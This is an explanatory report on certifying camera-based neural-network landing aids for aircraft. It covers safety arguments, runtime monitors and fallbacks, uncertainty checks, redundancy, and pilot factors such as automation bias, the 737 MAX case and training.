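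With a definition this broad, engineers could cover every cause with a single entry, "the network gives a wrong estimate". This would make the first premise much easier to satisfy but the second harder, because the mitigation would have to work even for causes that nobody has identified. The study's table of network failures lists only robustness failures and out-of-distribution inputs, although the discussion treats wrong estimates from ordinary images as a central problem.

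In the 2023 version of the argument, requirements on the component itself had to mitigate every failure. Such requirements cannot mitigate a wrong estimate from an ordinary image, because the filter lets ordinary images through and the network has nothing to compare its estimate with. The 2026 version therefore allows downstream equipment to mitigate the failure. For the runway system, the flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

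This requirement leaves several dangerous cases open. If two networks agree on the same wrong position, for example, no announcement follows. The study does not define how far apart the estimates must be to "disagree", or how long a cycle lasts. At the dataset's rate of one image per second, ten cycles would take ten seconds, twice as long as the airliner in the earlier example takes to leave the runway. At ten images per second, they would take a more reasonable one second.

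Even a prompt announcement only replaces incorrect steering with a loss of steering, which the hazard assessment also rates as catastrophic. A supervising pilot could then take over, but the version without a pilot would need another way to keep the aircraft straight, and the sample requirements do not include one. Paul and colleagues describe the three-camera arrangement as a simple, notional example, so it should not be judged as a finished design, but the argument for innocuity cannot succeed until a working arrangement replaces it.

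Moving part of the burden downstream is still sensible, because the goal is to keep the aircraft on the runway, which does not require every network to always be right. However, the engineers who design the downstream checks need to know how often the networks fail. The study lists as an open question how to quantify a network's failure probability the way engineers do for ordinary sensors. Without that figure, engineers cannot complete a fault tree and show that the system meets the limit of one in a billion.

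### How an argument differs from a checklist

Under DO-178C, the objectives are fixed, and the applicant and the authority agree only on how to meet them. Daw and Holloway explain that with the Overarching Properties, the applicant also has to propose the objectives and justify why they are sufficient. The working group behind the properties wanted to publish standard criteria for judging them, but dropped the idea after case studies in 2018 revealed weaknesses in it.

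The two methods overlap at the lower levels. For the flight recorder's power supply, a level D system, Paul and colleagues matched most of their premises to reviews and tests that resemble those in existing standards. They left out the premises about harmful training samples and training on the intended data because they treated training data as detailed requirements, and level D exempts detailed requirements from such checks. That exemption would not apply at level A, and the 2026 study does not specify what evidence would be enough for each premise.

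Luettig and colleagues tried both approaches on a neural network that detects which devices are connected to an aircraft's computers. They met key objectives of EASA's process, although many others did not apply to their system. They then worked through the Overarching Properties and found several "defeaters", gaps or counterarguments that could invalidate a safety claim. This is some evidence in favour of arguments, but it comes from a single system, and one of the researchers, Daw, also advocates the properties.

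The runway network's results at night show how a safety argument differs from a checklist. The team tested the network on night images, so it would pass a checklist that required only such a test. In a safety argument, the team would have to explain why a loss of 15.7 is good enough. The GE study provides no basis for that explanation, because its requirements set no limit on the loss. A good checklist could include a limit too, but only if the people who wrote it had anticipated the problem.

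Arguments are also harder to reuse. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments for three machine-learned systems. They share some features, but their strategies differ with the technology and its use. An authority that had accepted an argument for landing guidance would therefore still have to examine much of the reasoning for an engine monitor from scratch. This takes time and expertise, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions.

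People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a structured argument. Daw and Holloway report that later work on the flight recorder's power supply could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were, but did establish innocuity. In the 2023 version of the argument, however, innocuity depends on correctness, so unless the later work used a different argument, it did not establish innocuity either.

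## What protects the aircraft when the network is wrong?

The safety argument for GE's runway system relies on other equipment to catch the networks' errors. For example, Paul and colleagues propose an alarm for when three networks disagree. Such an alarm is a runtime monitor, a separate check that evaluates inputs or outputs during flight and can reject them or trigger a fallback. A camera landing system can combine several defences, but none of them catches every error.

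| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Images unlike the training data, such as solid cloud | A wrong pose from an ordinary-looking image |
| Uncertainty estimate and geometric check | Blurred corners, or corners that do not fit the runway's shape | Errors that affect all corners consistently |
| Cross-check against other guidance | The wrong runway, or a sudden jump in position | Errors smaller than those of the other source |
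| Simpler function that takes over | Any error that a monitor detects in time | Errors that raise no alarm, or raise it too late |

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

An input filter looks for out-of-distribution inputs. The simplest kind checks whether an image's brightness, contrast and sharpness are within the limits of the operational design domain. For a more elaborate filter, developers record the values that the training images produce in one of the network's later layers. The filter then measures how far a new image's values are from them.

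Cima and colleagues warn that all performance guarantees depend on new images resembling the test images. Filtering enforces this assumption in flight, but it does not perfectly separate right poses from wrong ones. The network may still locate a runway correctly when the image includes a solar farm, even if no training image contains one. An image that passes the filter could also produce a wrong pose, for example if snow along one edge makes the runway look too narrow.

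Even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose they occur on one approach in 1,000, and the filter rejects 95% of these approaches but also 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 approaches, it correctly rejects 95, misses 5 and needlessly rejects 999, so more than nine in ten rejections are false. The designer can loosen the filter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more of the dangerous cases.

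### How far to trust a stated uncertainty

A network can also output an uncertainty for each runway corner, which software converts into an uncertainty for the pose. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares three ways of doing the conversion by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration means that the ranges contain the true value as often as stated, so a 95% range contains it 95% of the time. Sharpness means that the ranges are narrow. Both are necessary because a system could be well calibrated while giving the same large uncertainty for every image, which would not help anyone tell a good pose from a bad one.

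Klushyn and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates of Airbus's landing network on more than a million real images, taken by day and night from 6,000 metres out until touchdown. The estimates matched the actual errors well for the corners. They matched less well for the aircraft's position, partly because the conversion from corners to position is inaccurate at long range and partly because it ignores errors in the camera's calibration.

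The network failed on several images taken in fog at Charlotte, a condition unlike its training data, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently reflect these failures. It had learned how large its errors usually are in familiar conditions, which is little guide to their size in unfamiliar ones.

False confidence can spread to the rest of the navigation system. Airbus's design combines the camera's position with satellite, ILS, inertial and radio altimeter data, and gives more weight to sources with less stated uncertainty. If the camera has a stated uncertainty of 3 metres and satellite navigation one of 5 metres, the usual formula gives the camera a weight of

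(1/3²) ÷ (1/3² + 1/5²) ≈ 0.74.

A 40-metre error in the camera position would then shift the combined position by about 29 metres, unless another check rejected the camera position first.

### Do the corners fit the runway?

Satellite receivers have long detected faulty signals by using more satellites than they need and checking whether all the signals fit a single position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by researchers at Stanford and Airbus, applies this idea to runway corners. The software finds the pose that best fits the four corners the network located, then checks how far those corners lie from where that pose would put them. If the mismatch is too large for the stated uncertainties, the software rejects the image.

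The researchers trained their networks on 10,093 images from the LARD dataset and validated them on another 1,261. The networks' error averaged between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. One of their real mistakes placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. The researchers simulated this error for all the validation images, and the resulting mismatches were clearly separate from the normal ones.

This is good evidence that the check catches one kind of large error, but weaker evidence that it would do so at new airports, because the researchers divided the images at random and the same runway could appear in both sets. The check also becomes less effective as the errors in the four corners become more alike. If a knock turns the camera slightly in its mount, all the corners shift in the same direction. An aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction would produce almost the same shift, so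 the software detects no error.

The designer also has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. Four corners provide two more numbers than the pose needs. If the stated uncertainties are correct, ordinary noise exceeds a threshold τ with probability

e^(−τ²/2).

The table shows the effect of three thresholds, assuming 540 images per approach with independent noise, and a fault that shifts the mismatch by five standard deviations.

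| False alarms per image | Threshold τ | Average false alarms | Faults missed per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | One every 2 approaches | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 | One every 19 approaches | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 | One every 185 approaches | 38% |

These rates are sensitive to the stated uncertainties. The researchers found that their stated uncertainties were slightly too small and suggested increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, the strictest threshold in the table would produce a false alarm about once in 3,000 images instead of once in 100,000. If the stated uncertainties were too large, the check would miss more faults.

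Waiting for several failed images in a row before raising an alarm removes many false alarms. At six images per second, three in a row take half a second. But if glare causes the failures, the glare will probably still be there in the next image, so waiting helps less than it would if the failures were independent.

### How wrong can an accepted pose be?

A pose that passes the geometric check may still contain a fault. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* therefore adds a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a fault. The system compares this bound with the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system declares itself unavailable, even though the pose may be accurate.

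The formula is

protection level = g × λ + k × σ.

The first term covers a missed fault. Here λ is the size of the mismatch at which a fault has the permitted chance of escaping the check, and g is how many metres the worst such fault moves the position per unit of mismatch. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k depends on the accepted risk.

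The researchers simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with a typical error of one pixel per coordinate. They accepted a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and assumed that each corner is faulty in 1 image in 10,000. Half the accepted risk was for noise and half for faults. With four corners, about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault, so the share of faults that the check may miss is

(0.5 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 1/80.

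At 2 kilometres from the runway, the protection levels were more than 700 metres along the approach and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically, which is far too wide for automatic landing. When another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, they shrank to less than 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. Adding points along the runway's edges also helped, and at 1 kilometre, using 30 points instead of four reduced the protection level along the approach from over 400 metres to under 26.

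The 2.5-metre figure is too optimistic for a real aircraft because it leaves out errors in the supplied orientation. At 2 kilometres, a heading error of 0.1° shifts the calculated position by about 3.5 metres.

The guarantee also depends on how many corners are wrong at once. With four corners and an unknown orientation, it covers only one faulty corner, and the misplaced runway end in the earlier experiment involved two. If faults are independent, two corners are wrong together in about 6 images in 100 million, which is less than 1% of the accepted risk. If a tenth of the faults at one corner also affect its neighbour, that pair alone is wrong in 1 image in 100,000, which equals the entire accepted risk.

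Nobody has yet measured how often the network misplaces corners on real approaches, which the researchers leave for future work. The risk they accept is also much higher than the older autoland standard of one undetected guidance failure in two billion approaches.

### Cross-checks against other guidance

A camera-based pose estimate may fit the runway's shape perfectly but be for the wrong runway. Satellite guidance can catch this mistake because parallel runways are usually much further apart than the normal satellite error. It is less useful for catching small errors. If the satellite position has a standard deviation of 5 metres and the camera position has one of 3 metres, their difference has a standard deviation of about 5.8 metres. An alarm set at five times that value would not go off for disagreements of up to about 29 metres.

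Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so they work without outside signals and quickly reveal an implausible jump in the network's position estimate. But their own position error grows with time. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration adds half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A radio altimeter measures height directly, but it measures height above the ground below the aircraft, which may be higher or lower than the runway.

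If two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system needs a third source, or a good reason to trust one of the two, to determine which. This is a problem for a landing camera meant as a backup for satellite navigation. At an airport without an ILS, satellite navigation is the best cross-check on the camera, and jamming removes it when the camera is most useful.

### Three channels are not always three opinions

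Aircraft designers often use three or four copies of important equipment and let them vote. Suppose that each of three camera channels is wrong once in 1,000 landings. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together with a probability of about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all three. The shared part alone has a probability of

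1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000.

That is more than 30 times the independent figure, and adding a fourth or a tenth identical channel would not reduce it. Shared errors are also more harmful to a vote than independent ones. If the system uses the middle of three values, two independent errors in opposite directions leave the correct value in the middle, but a shared error tends to push all the values the same way.

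A low sun ahead of the aircraft causes glare in every forward-facing camera at once. An unfamiliar marking can also make all the networks fail together, even if the cameras are perfect. Three networks trained on the same images may all mistake an old threshold bar, still visible under new paint, for the real one if no training image shows such a bar. Using different sensors helps with glare, and using different training data helps with markings. Neither would help if the systems shared a database with the wrong runway width.

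### Monitor, switch and fallback

Run-time assurance uses a monitor and a fallback to keep a function that nobody can fully verify within limits that engineers can verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control (2023)* describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. The paper gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance, which is already used in aircraft and contains no machine learning. The pilot flies, while a simpler system monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground and takes over only to prevent a crash.

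ASTM F3269, an industry standard first written for unmanned aircraft, sets out this type of design. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applied the 2017 edition to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline independently of the network, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A "contingency manager" used that estimate to predict whether the aircraft would stay within limits, and ordered normal speed, slow or halt.

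Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, and it shortens the stopping distance. An aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from 5 metres per second. Another monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after a temporary problem.

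To provoke errors, Cofer's team used poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the demonstrations. The presentation doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of missed errors, so it shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

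The three monitors were also not fully independent. The image-processing monitor could reset the satellite-based position, and the inertial monitor started from whichever of the other two estimates was better. If the image-processing monitor followed the wrong painted line, all three could therefore have the same error.

Cofer warns more generally that the monitor and fallback may be as hard to verify as the network. For a landing camera, the corner check should be much easier to verify because it is short, conventional code. A monitor that has to recognise a closed runway would probably need its own trained network. The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

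### Why height decides the fallback

An approaching aircraft cannot stop and wait as a taxiing one can. A landing system modeled on F3269 might accept a pose only if the image passes the filter, the corners fit, the protection level is below the alert limit and other guidance agrees. If any check failed, the system would ignore that image and rely briefly on the aircraft's recent motion. After one second without an acceptable pose, it would switch to the fallback for the rest of the approach, because switching back and forth near the ground could be dangerous.

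The available fallbacks depend on the aircraft's height. The table assumes an airliner flying at 70 metres per second (136 knots) on a 3° path and therefore descending at about 3.7 metres per second.

| Height | Time to the ground | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m (1,000 ft) | 82 s | Continue on an ILS or satellite guidance, or go around |
| 60 m (200 ft) | 16 s | A pilot who sees the runway lands by eye; otherwise go around |
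| 15 m (50 ft) | 4 s | Go around, possibly touching the ground |
| On the runway | None | Keep straight and brake |

A go-around is a good fallback because it does not require knowing exactly where the runway is. Conventional instruments provide the attitude and airspeed needed to climb. But the aircraft keeps descending while the monitor decides and the controls take effect. If the descent rate is v, the delay is t and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at a, the height lost is

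v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

With an upward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a total delay of 1.5 seconds, an automatic go-around loses about 12 metres of height. If the monitor takes one second and the pilot another three, the loss is about 21 metres. If the monitor waits ten seconds before an automatic go-around, the loss is about 45 metres. These figures leave out the time the engines need to reach full power.

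At 15 metres, the automatic go-around would just clear the ground, but the pilot's would not. Briefly touching the runway during a go-around is usually harmless, but misleading guidance may have put the aircraft over grass or a parked aeroplane. The monitor therefore has to detect sideways errors well above 15 metres. Daedalean's guidance stops at 100 feet (30 metres). In this example, that leaves a little height for the pilot's go-around, but not enough if the monitor is slow to detect the error.

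Conventional fail-operational autoland avoids the problem by completing the landing with the parts that still work. A camera system could do the same only if it had a second source of guidance accurate enough for landing, which is hardest to provide at airports without an ILS.

A needless go-around uses fuel, disturbs other traffic and adds some risk, so a designer cannot just make the monitor as cautious as possible. If every false alarm led to a go-around, even the strictest threshold in the earlier table would cause about three a day in a fleet that makes 600 landings a day.

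### Deliberate interference

An attacker could also try to cause errors by changing what the camera sees or by tampering with the images or the runway database. Engineers cannot treat this like a random fault with a known probability, because the attacker can look for an error that the monitor accepts and may repeat it. Voting among similar cameras offers little protection if they all see the same altered scene.

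A cross-check that uses no images helps more, because an attacker would have to falsify both sources consistently. Airport security and protection of the stored data also matter. A go-around is useful whatever caused the error, as long as something triggers it.

### Recording, drift and retraining

Monitoring has to continue after approval because operating conditions can change even if the network's weights stay the same, such as when airports repaint markings or install new lights. Engineers call the resulting gradual change in inputs or performance "drift". To investigate it, they need recordings of the images, the network's outputs, the monitor's decisions and other guidance from the same moments. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers explaining the system's behaviour after operations as well as during development.

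Keeping every image from a 90-second approach takes about 6.5 gigabytes before compression, at 12 megapixels, six images a second and one byte per pixel. Keeping only a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the detected runway reduces this to about 9 megabytes. But if the network chose the wrong runway, the crop would not show the right one. A sensible compromise is to keep full images when a monitor raises an alarm, plus a random sample of the others to check for errors the monitor missed.

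Operators of a large fleet can detect some changes quickly. A fleet with 600 landings a day completes 1,000 approaches in less than two days. If the filter normally rejects images on 1% of approaches, about 10 of those 1,000 should have rejections, give or take 3, so a rise to 20 would be a clear warning. If a dangerous error normally occurs once in 100,000 landings, the same fleet would need more than four years to complete the million landings in which 10 errors would be expected. Operators therefore have to watch for early signs such as rejected images and disagreements between sensors, although an error that causes neither could go unnoticed for a long time.

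If developers find a weakness in the network from the recordings, they may retrain it. Researchers did this with Boeing's experimental taxiing network after finding failures in a flight simulator. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, retraining eliminated several failure cases and improved overall performance. But retraining can change every weight, so a network that now handles glare may do worse on wet runways. Developers can check for this by running the old and new versions on the same recorded approaches, and then measure the new version's accuracy on fresh test images.

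One goal of F3269 is to make such updates easier. Cofer explains that the FAA would have to accept that the monitors and architecture keep the aircraft safe before a manufacturer could change the network without recertifying the aircraft. This is plausible for a taxiing aircraft that can stop when a separate sensor shows it leaving the centreline, but harder to justify for the landing checks. The corner check relies on uncertainties that the network produces, and the protection level relies on an assumed rate of faulty corners. Retraining can change both. If a new network made ten times as many errors, a monitor that still missed 1 fault in 80 would let ten times as many through.

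## Can the pilot be relied on to catch the error?

Errors that get past the monitors reach the pilot. When an assistance function is approved at a modest assurance level, it is usually on the assumption that the pilot will catch a wrong output before it does harm. To do that, the pilot has to notice that something does not fit, doubt the aid, work out what is wrong, and act in time.

### Sixteen seconds from 200 feet

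Suppose an airliner is flying a 3° approach at 70 metres per second (136 knots), and the pilot is following a camera-based cue on a display. At 200 feet (60 metres), about 16 seconds before touchdown, the cue starts to drift right at one metre per second. The pilot keeps the aircraft on the cue, so the display shows the aircraft as centred.

The only sign of the error is outside the window. From an aircraft on course, the runway's centreline looks vertical. From one side it appears to lean, by an angle of

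tilt = arctan(sideways offset ÷ height).

The table shows how the tilt grows. The times for the pilot's steps are illustrative.

| Time since the drift began | Height | Offset | Tilt | Pilot's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 45 m | 4 m | 5° | Notices that the runway looks wrong |
| 6 s | 38 m | 6 m | 9° | Doubts the cue |
| 9 s | 27 m | 9 m | 19° | Concludes that the guidance is faulty |
| 11 s | 19 m | 11 m | 30° | Starts a go-around |

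With the upward acceleration assumed earlier, the aircraft sinks another 7 metres before it climbs, so it clears the ground by about 12 metres. If the pilot hesitates for four more seconds, the aircraft touches the ground roughly 15 metres from the centreline.

Doubting the cue may be the hardest step for the pilot. A crosswind can push an aircraft to the right just as a faulty cue can, and a pilot who blames the wind may wait for the cue to bring the aircraft back. But the pilot does not always need to diagnose the error. If the airline requires a go-around whenever the aircraft is not lined up by a certain height, the pilot can act without knowing why it is off line.

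The most dangerous drifts are slow enough to escape notice at first but fast enough to put the aircraft near the runway's edge. With a faster drift of five metres per second, the tilt reaches 5° within a second. With a slower drift of 0.3 metres per second, the aircraft lands only 5 metres off the centreline, which is usually harmless.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a safety assessment expects too much of pilots. The aircraft's MCAS function was conventional software, not AI, and relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing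 346 people in total.

Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and start correcting it within about three seconds. If Boeing had graded it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor.

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and other alerts, which competed for the pilots' attention.

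The pilots noticed quickly that something was wrong, but finding the cause was harder, especially because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air captain countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times without switching off the electric motor that caused it. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had switched it off and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

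Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in the safety assessments of significant changes to airliners, and to obtain the data and assumptions behind those assessments. A manufacturer of a landing aid should therefore expect to justify its assumptions about pilots with tests that reproduce the whole failure, including every alert and distraction.

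Such tests would need very good results to justify a lower severity grade. If pilots catch nine wrong outputs in ten, they reduce accidents only tenfold. To make up for the ten-thousandfold difference between the limits for catastrophic and major failures, they could miss no more than 1 wrong output in 10,000. By the rule used earlier for landings, showing this would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. The FAA does not calculate severity this way, but the comparison shows how much the lower grade depends on pilots catching errors.

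### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simple simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to monitor, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to point out. The students had little training and nothing at stake, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an airline pilot would make the same mistake.

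Professional pilots can also follow wrong automated advice. Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of modern airliners in a simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998). Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although other instruments indicated that it was healthy. Shutting down an engine that might be on fire is a cautious choice, so this result probably exaggerates how readily pilots would follow other wrong advice. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

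*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of support for diversions. Thirty-two professional pilots, most of them first officers, each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone in X-Plane, with some real cockpit controls and a tablet. They were split into four groups of eight. The first group's tablet only listed airports with their runways, weather and distance. The second group's also recommended up to three airports in an emergency. The third group had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The fourth had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

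The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a trained network. This makes little difference to trust, because the formula combined so many criteria that a pilot could hardly tell why an airport was ranked first.

Each pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and a closed destination. Only the system's recommendation in the last scenario was designed to be subtly wrong. A power cut had closed Hamburg, and the system recommended nearby Hanover but did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, and how much faster each group was than the group without AI in the engine-failure scenario.

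| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

The difference between one pilot and six is large, but the groups are very small. The 95% confidence interval for the sixfold increase runs from 0.92 to 39, so it just includes 1, which would mean no effect. A one-sided significance test gave p = 0.02, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for making three comparisons. The results for the other two groups are compatible with chance. Pilots who asked were told that Hanover was one of three airports the airline preferred, which may also have made it more attractive.

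The pilots' reasoning makes the effect more believable. Zhang and colleagues had told all the pilots that the system considered only what the table showed, so they could have known that it ignored traffic. The two pilots in the recommendations group who did think of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and looked for their own options.

Continuous support could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. A warning colour can therefore influence a pilot almost as a recommendation does.

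Following the system was not always a sign of bias. The researchers expected pilots to resist its advice to take the heart-attack patient to Casablanca, but it was the closest airport, so 31 of the 32 went there, including seven of the eight without AI. In that scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Many pilots had already picked Casablanca for an urgent diversion, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. In the scenario where Hamburg closed, there was no time pressure and no clear difference in speed.

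These experiments tested diversion decisions, which take minutes. A pilot at 200 feet has far less time to question a cue but can check it against the runway, whereas nothing on the tablet showed how busy Hanover was. The results therefore do not show how often pilots would catch an error in landing guidance.

### When the pilot already knows

A pilot can most easily check an aid when the pilot could get the same information without it. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a machine-learning tool that warns A320 crews when an approach is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise such approaches themselves and know how to correct them, which suggests the tool may not be necessary.

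The pilots' claim may be too confident, since unstable approaches still contribute to runway accidents. But it points to a dilemma for designers, because a tool that detects things earlier or farther away than pilots can is more useful to them, but they are badly placed to judge whether it is right. On a clear day, pilots can easily check a camera landing aid against their own view of the runway, but they gain little from it. In haze, with the runway barely visible, the aid becomes more useful and harder to check.

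### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for people using the system. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to identify which outputs need an explanation, and to make the explanations clear and relevant enough for the user to judge whether the output is appropriate. The detail and timing have to suit the task and the user's expertise, and more detail should be available on request. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is.

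With the drifting cue, the pilot has no time to read an explanation. A useful display might draw the runway edges detected by the network over the camera image, so that the pilot can see whether they match the real runway. For a diversion, the pilot needs to know which factors the system considered. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 17 of the 32 pilots asked questions of this kind, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only three wondered why the system recommended a particular airport.

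Research is mixed on whether explanations help people catch errors. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, explanations of how a model works often increase trust in wrong advice as well as right, even among experts. One study found that they can reduce over-reliance, but under conditions that may be uncommon in practice. Displaying the model's confidence has worked better. Most of this research used simple, artificial tasks with non-experts, so it may not carry over to pilots.

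A confidence display helps only if low confidence tends to accompany errors. Suppose that a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and that pilots recognise an error whenever they check. Without a confidence display, they check half of the recommendations and catch 10 errors. With one, they check every low-confidence recommendation but only a tenth of the others. If 15 of the 20 errors carry low confidence, they catch

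15 + 1/10 × 5 = 15.5

errors on average. If only 5 do, they catch

5 + 1/10 × 15 = 6.5,

which is fewer than without the display. The second case is realistic for unfamiliar conditions, as the fog images that misled Airbus's landing network showed. Nor would a confidence figure have helped much at Hanover, because a system that ignores traffic can be very confident about the factors it does consider.

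ECA and IFALPA want pilots to see the confidence level of each option, but they also warn against promoting trust for its own sake. They call for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do. A display can raise trust without improving calibration, so a manufacturer should test whether pilots who use it reject more wrong outputs and still accept the right ones. Asking pilots whether they find the display helpful does not measure either.

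Making people decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance more dependably, but users tend to dislike it. Some pilots in the diversion study suggested it. One compared it to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer can give an independent opinion. Others wanted to set the criteria before the system ranked the airports. Both ideas suit a diversion with half an hour of fuel to spare, but a warning about a vehicle on the runway leaves too little time for either.

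### Skill loss and training

To catch a wrong landing cue, a pilot must judge from the view outside whether the aircraft is on course, which is the same skill needed to land without a cue. Pilots keep that skill by using it, and they get less practice if they follow a camera-based cue on every clear day.

Evidence suggests that pilots' ability to recognise problems declines more than their ability to handle the controls. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. The study was small and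 measured performance at one point in time, so it could not follow the loss of skill over a career, but pilots need the skills it found to be weaker in order to notice and diagnose a wrong cue.

Pilots will rarely see the aid fail in ordinary flying. If it gives misleading guidance once in 100,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year will see one such failure every 333 years on average. A pilot who has seen thousands of correct cues will also have learned to trust the aid. Simulator training therefore has to include failures, both obvious jumps and slow drifts without an alert, and they should come when the pilot does not expect them. A pilot who knows that the session is about faulty guidance will probably react faster than one who has flown eight uneventful hours.

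Training should also include correct guidance that looks odd, such as a cue that points the nose into a strong crosswind. Otherwise pilots may learn to reject the aid whenever they feel uneasy and make needless go-arounds. ECA and IFALPA want training to cover critical thinking and decisions under stress as well as the technology. They do not say how much practice would be enough, and an airline would have to find out by retesting its pilots some months after training.

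### What a second pilot adds

Airliners have a second pilot who can catch what the first one misses. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), of what would happen without that check. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, in which two pilots would be on board but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. A separate report covers flights with a single pilot from start to finish.

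Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe an experiment with nine crews in an Airbus A350 full-flight simulator in Munich. Each crew dealt with a sick passenger on one flight and the loss of two hydraulic systems on another. The captain was out of the cockpit when each problem began. In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain to come back on duty. In four of those eight runs, the crew changed the diversion airport after the captain returned.

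No AI was involved, and a changed choice does not prove that the first one was dangerous. Still, half is a high proportion, which suggests that a second opinion affects the outcome even when the first comes from an experienced pilot. Several pilots wanted software that would suggest airports as a second opinion when they were alone. Given the Hanover result, the software should probably make its suggestions only after the pilot has made a first choice.

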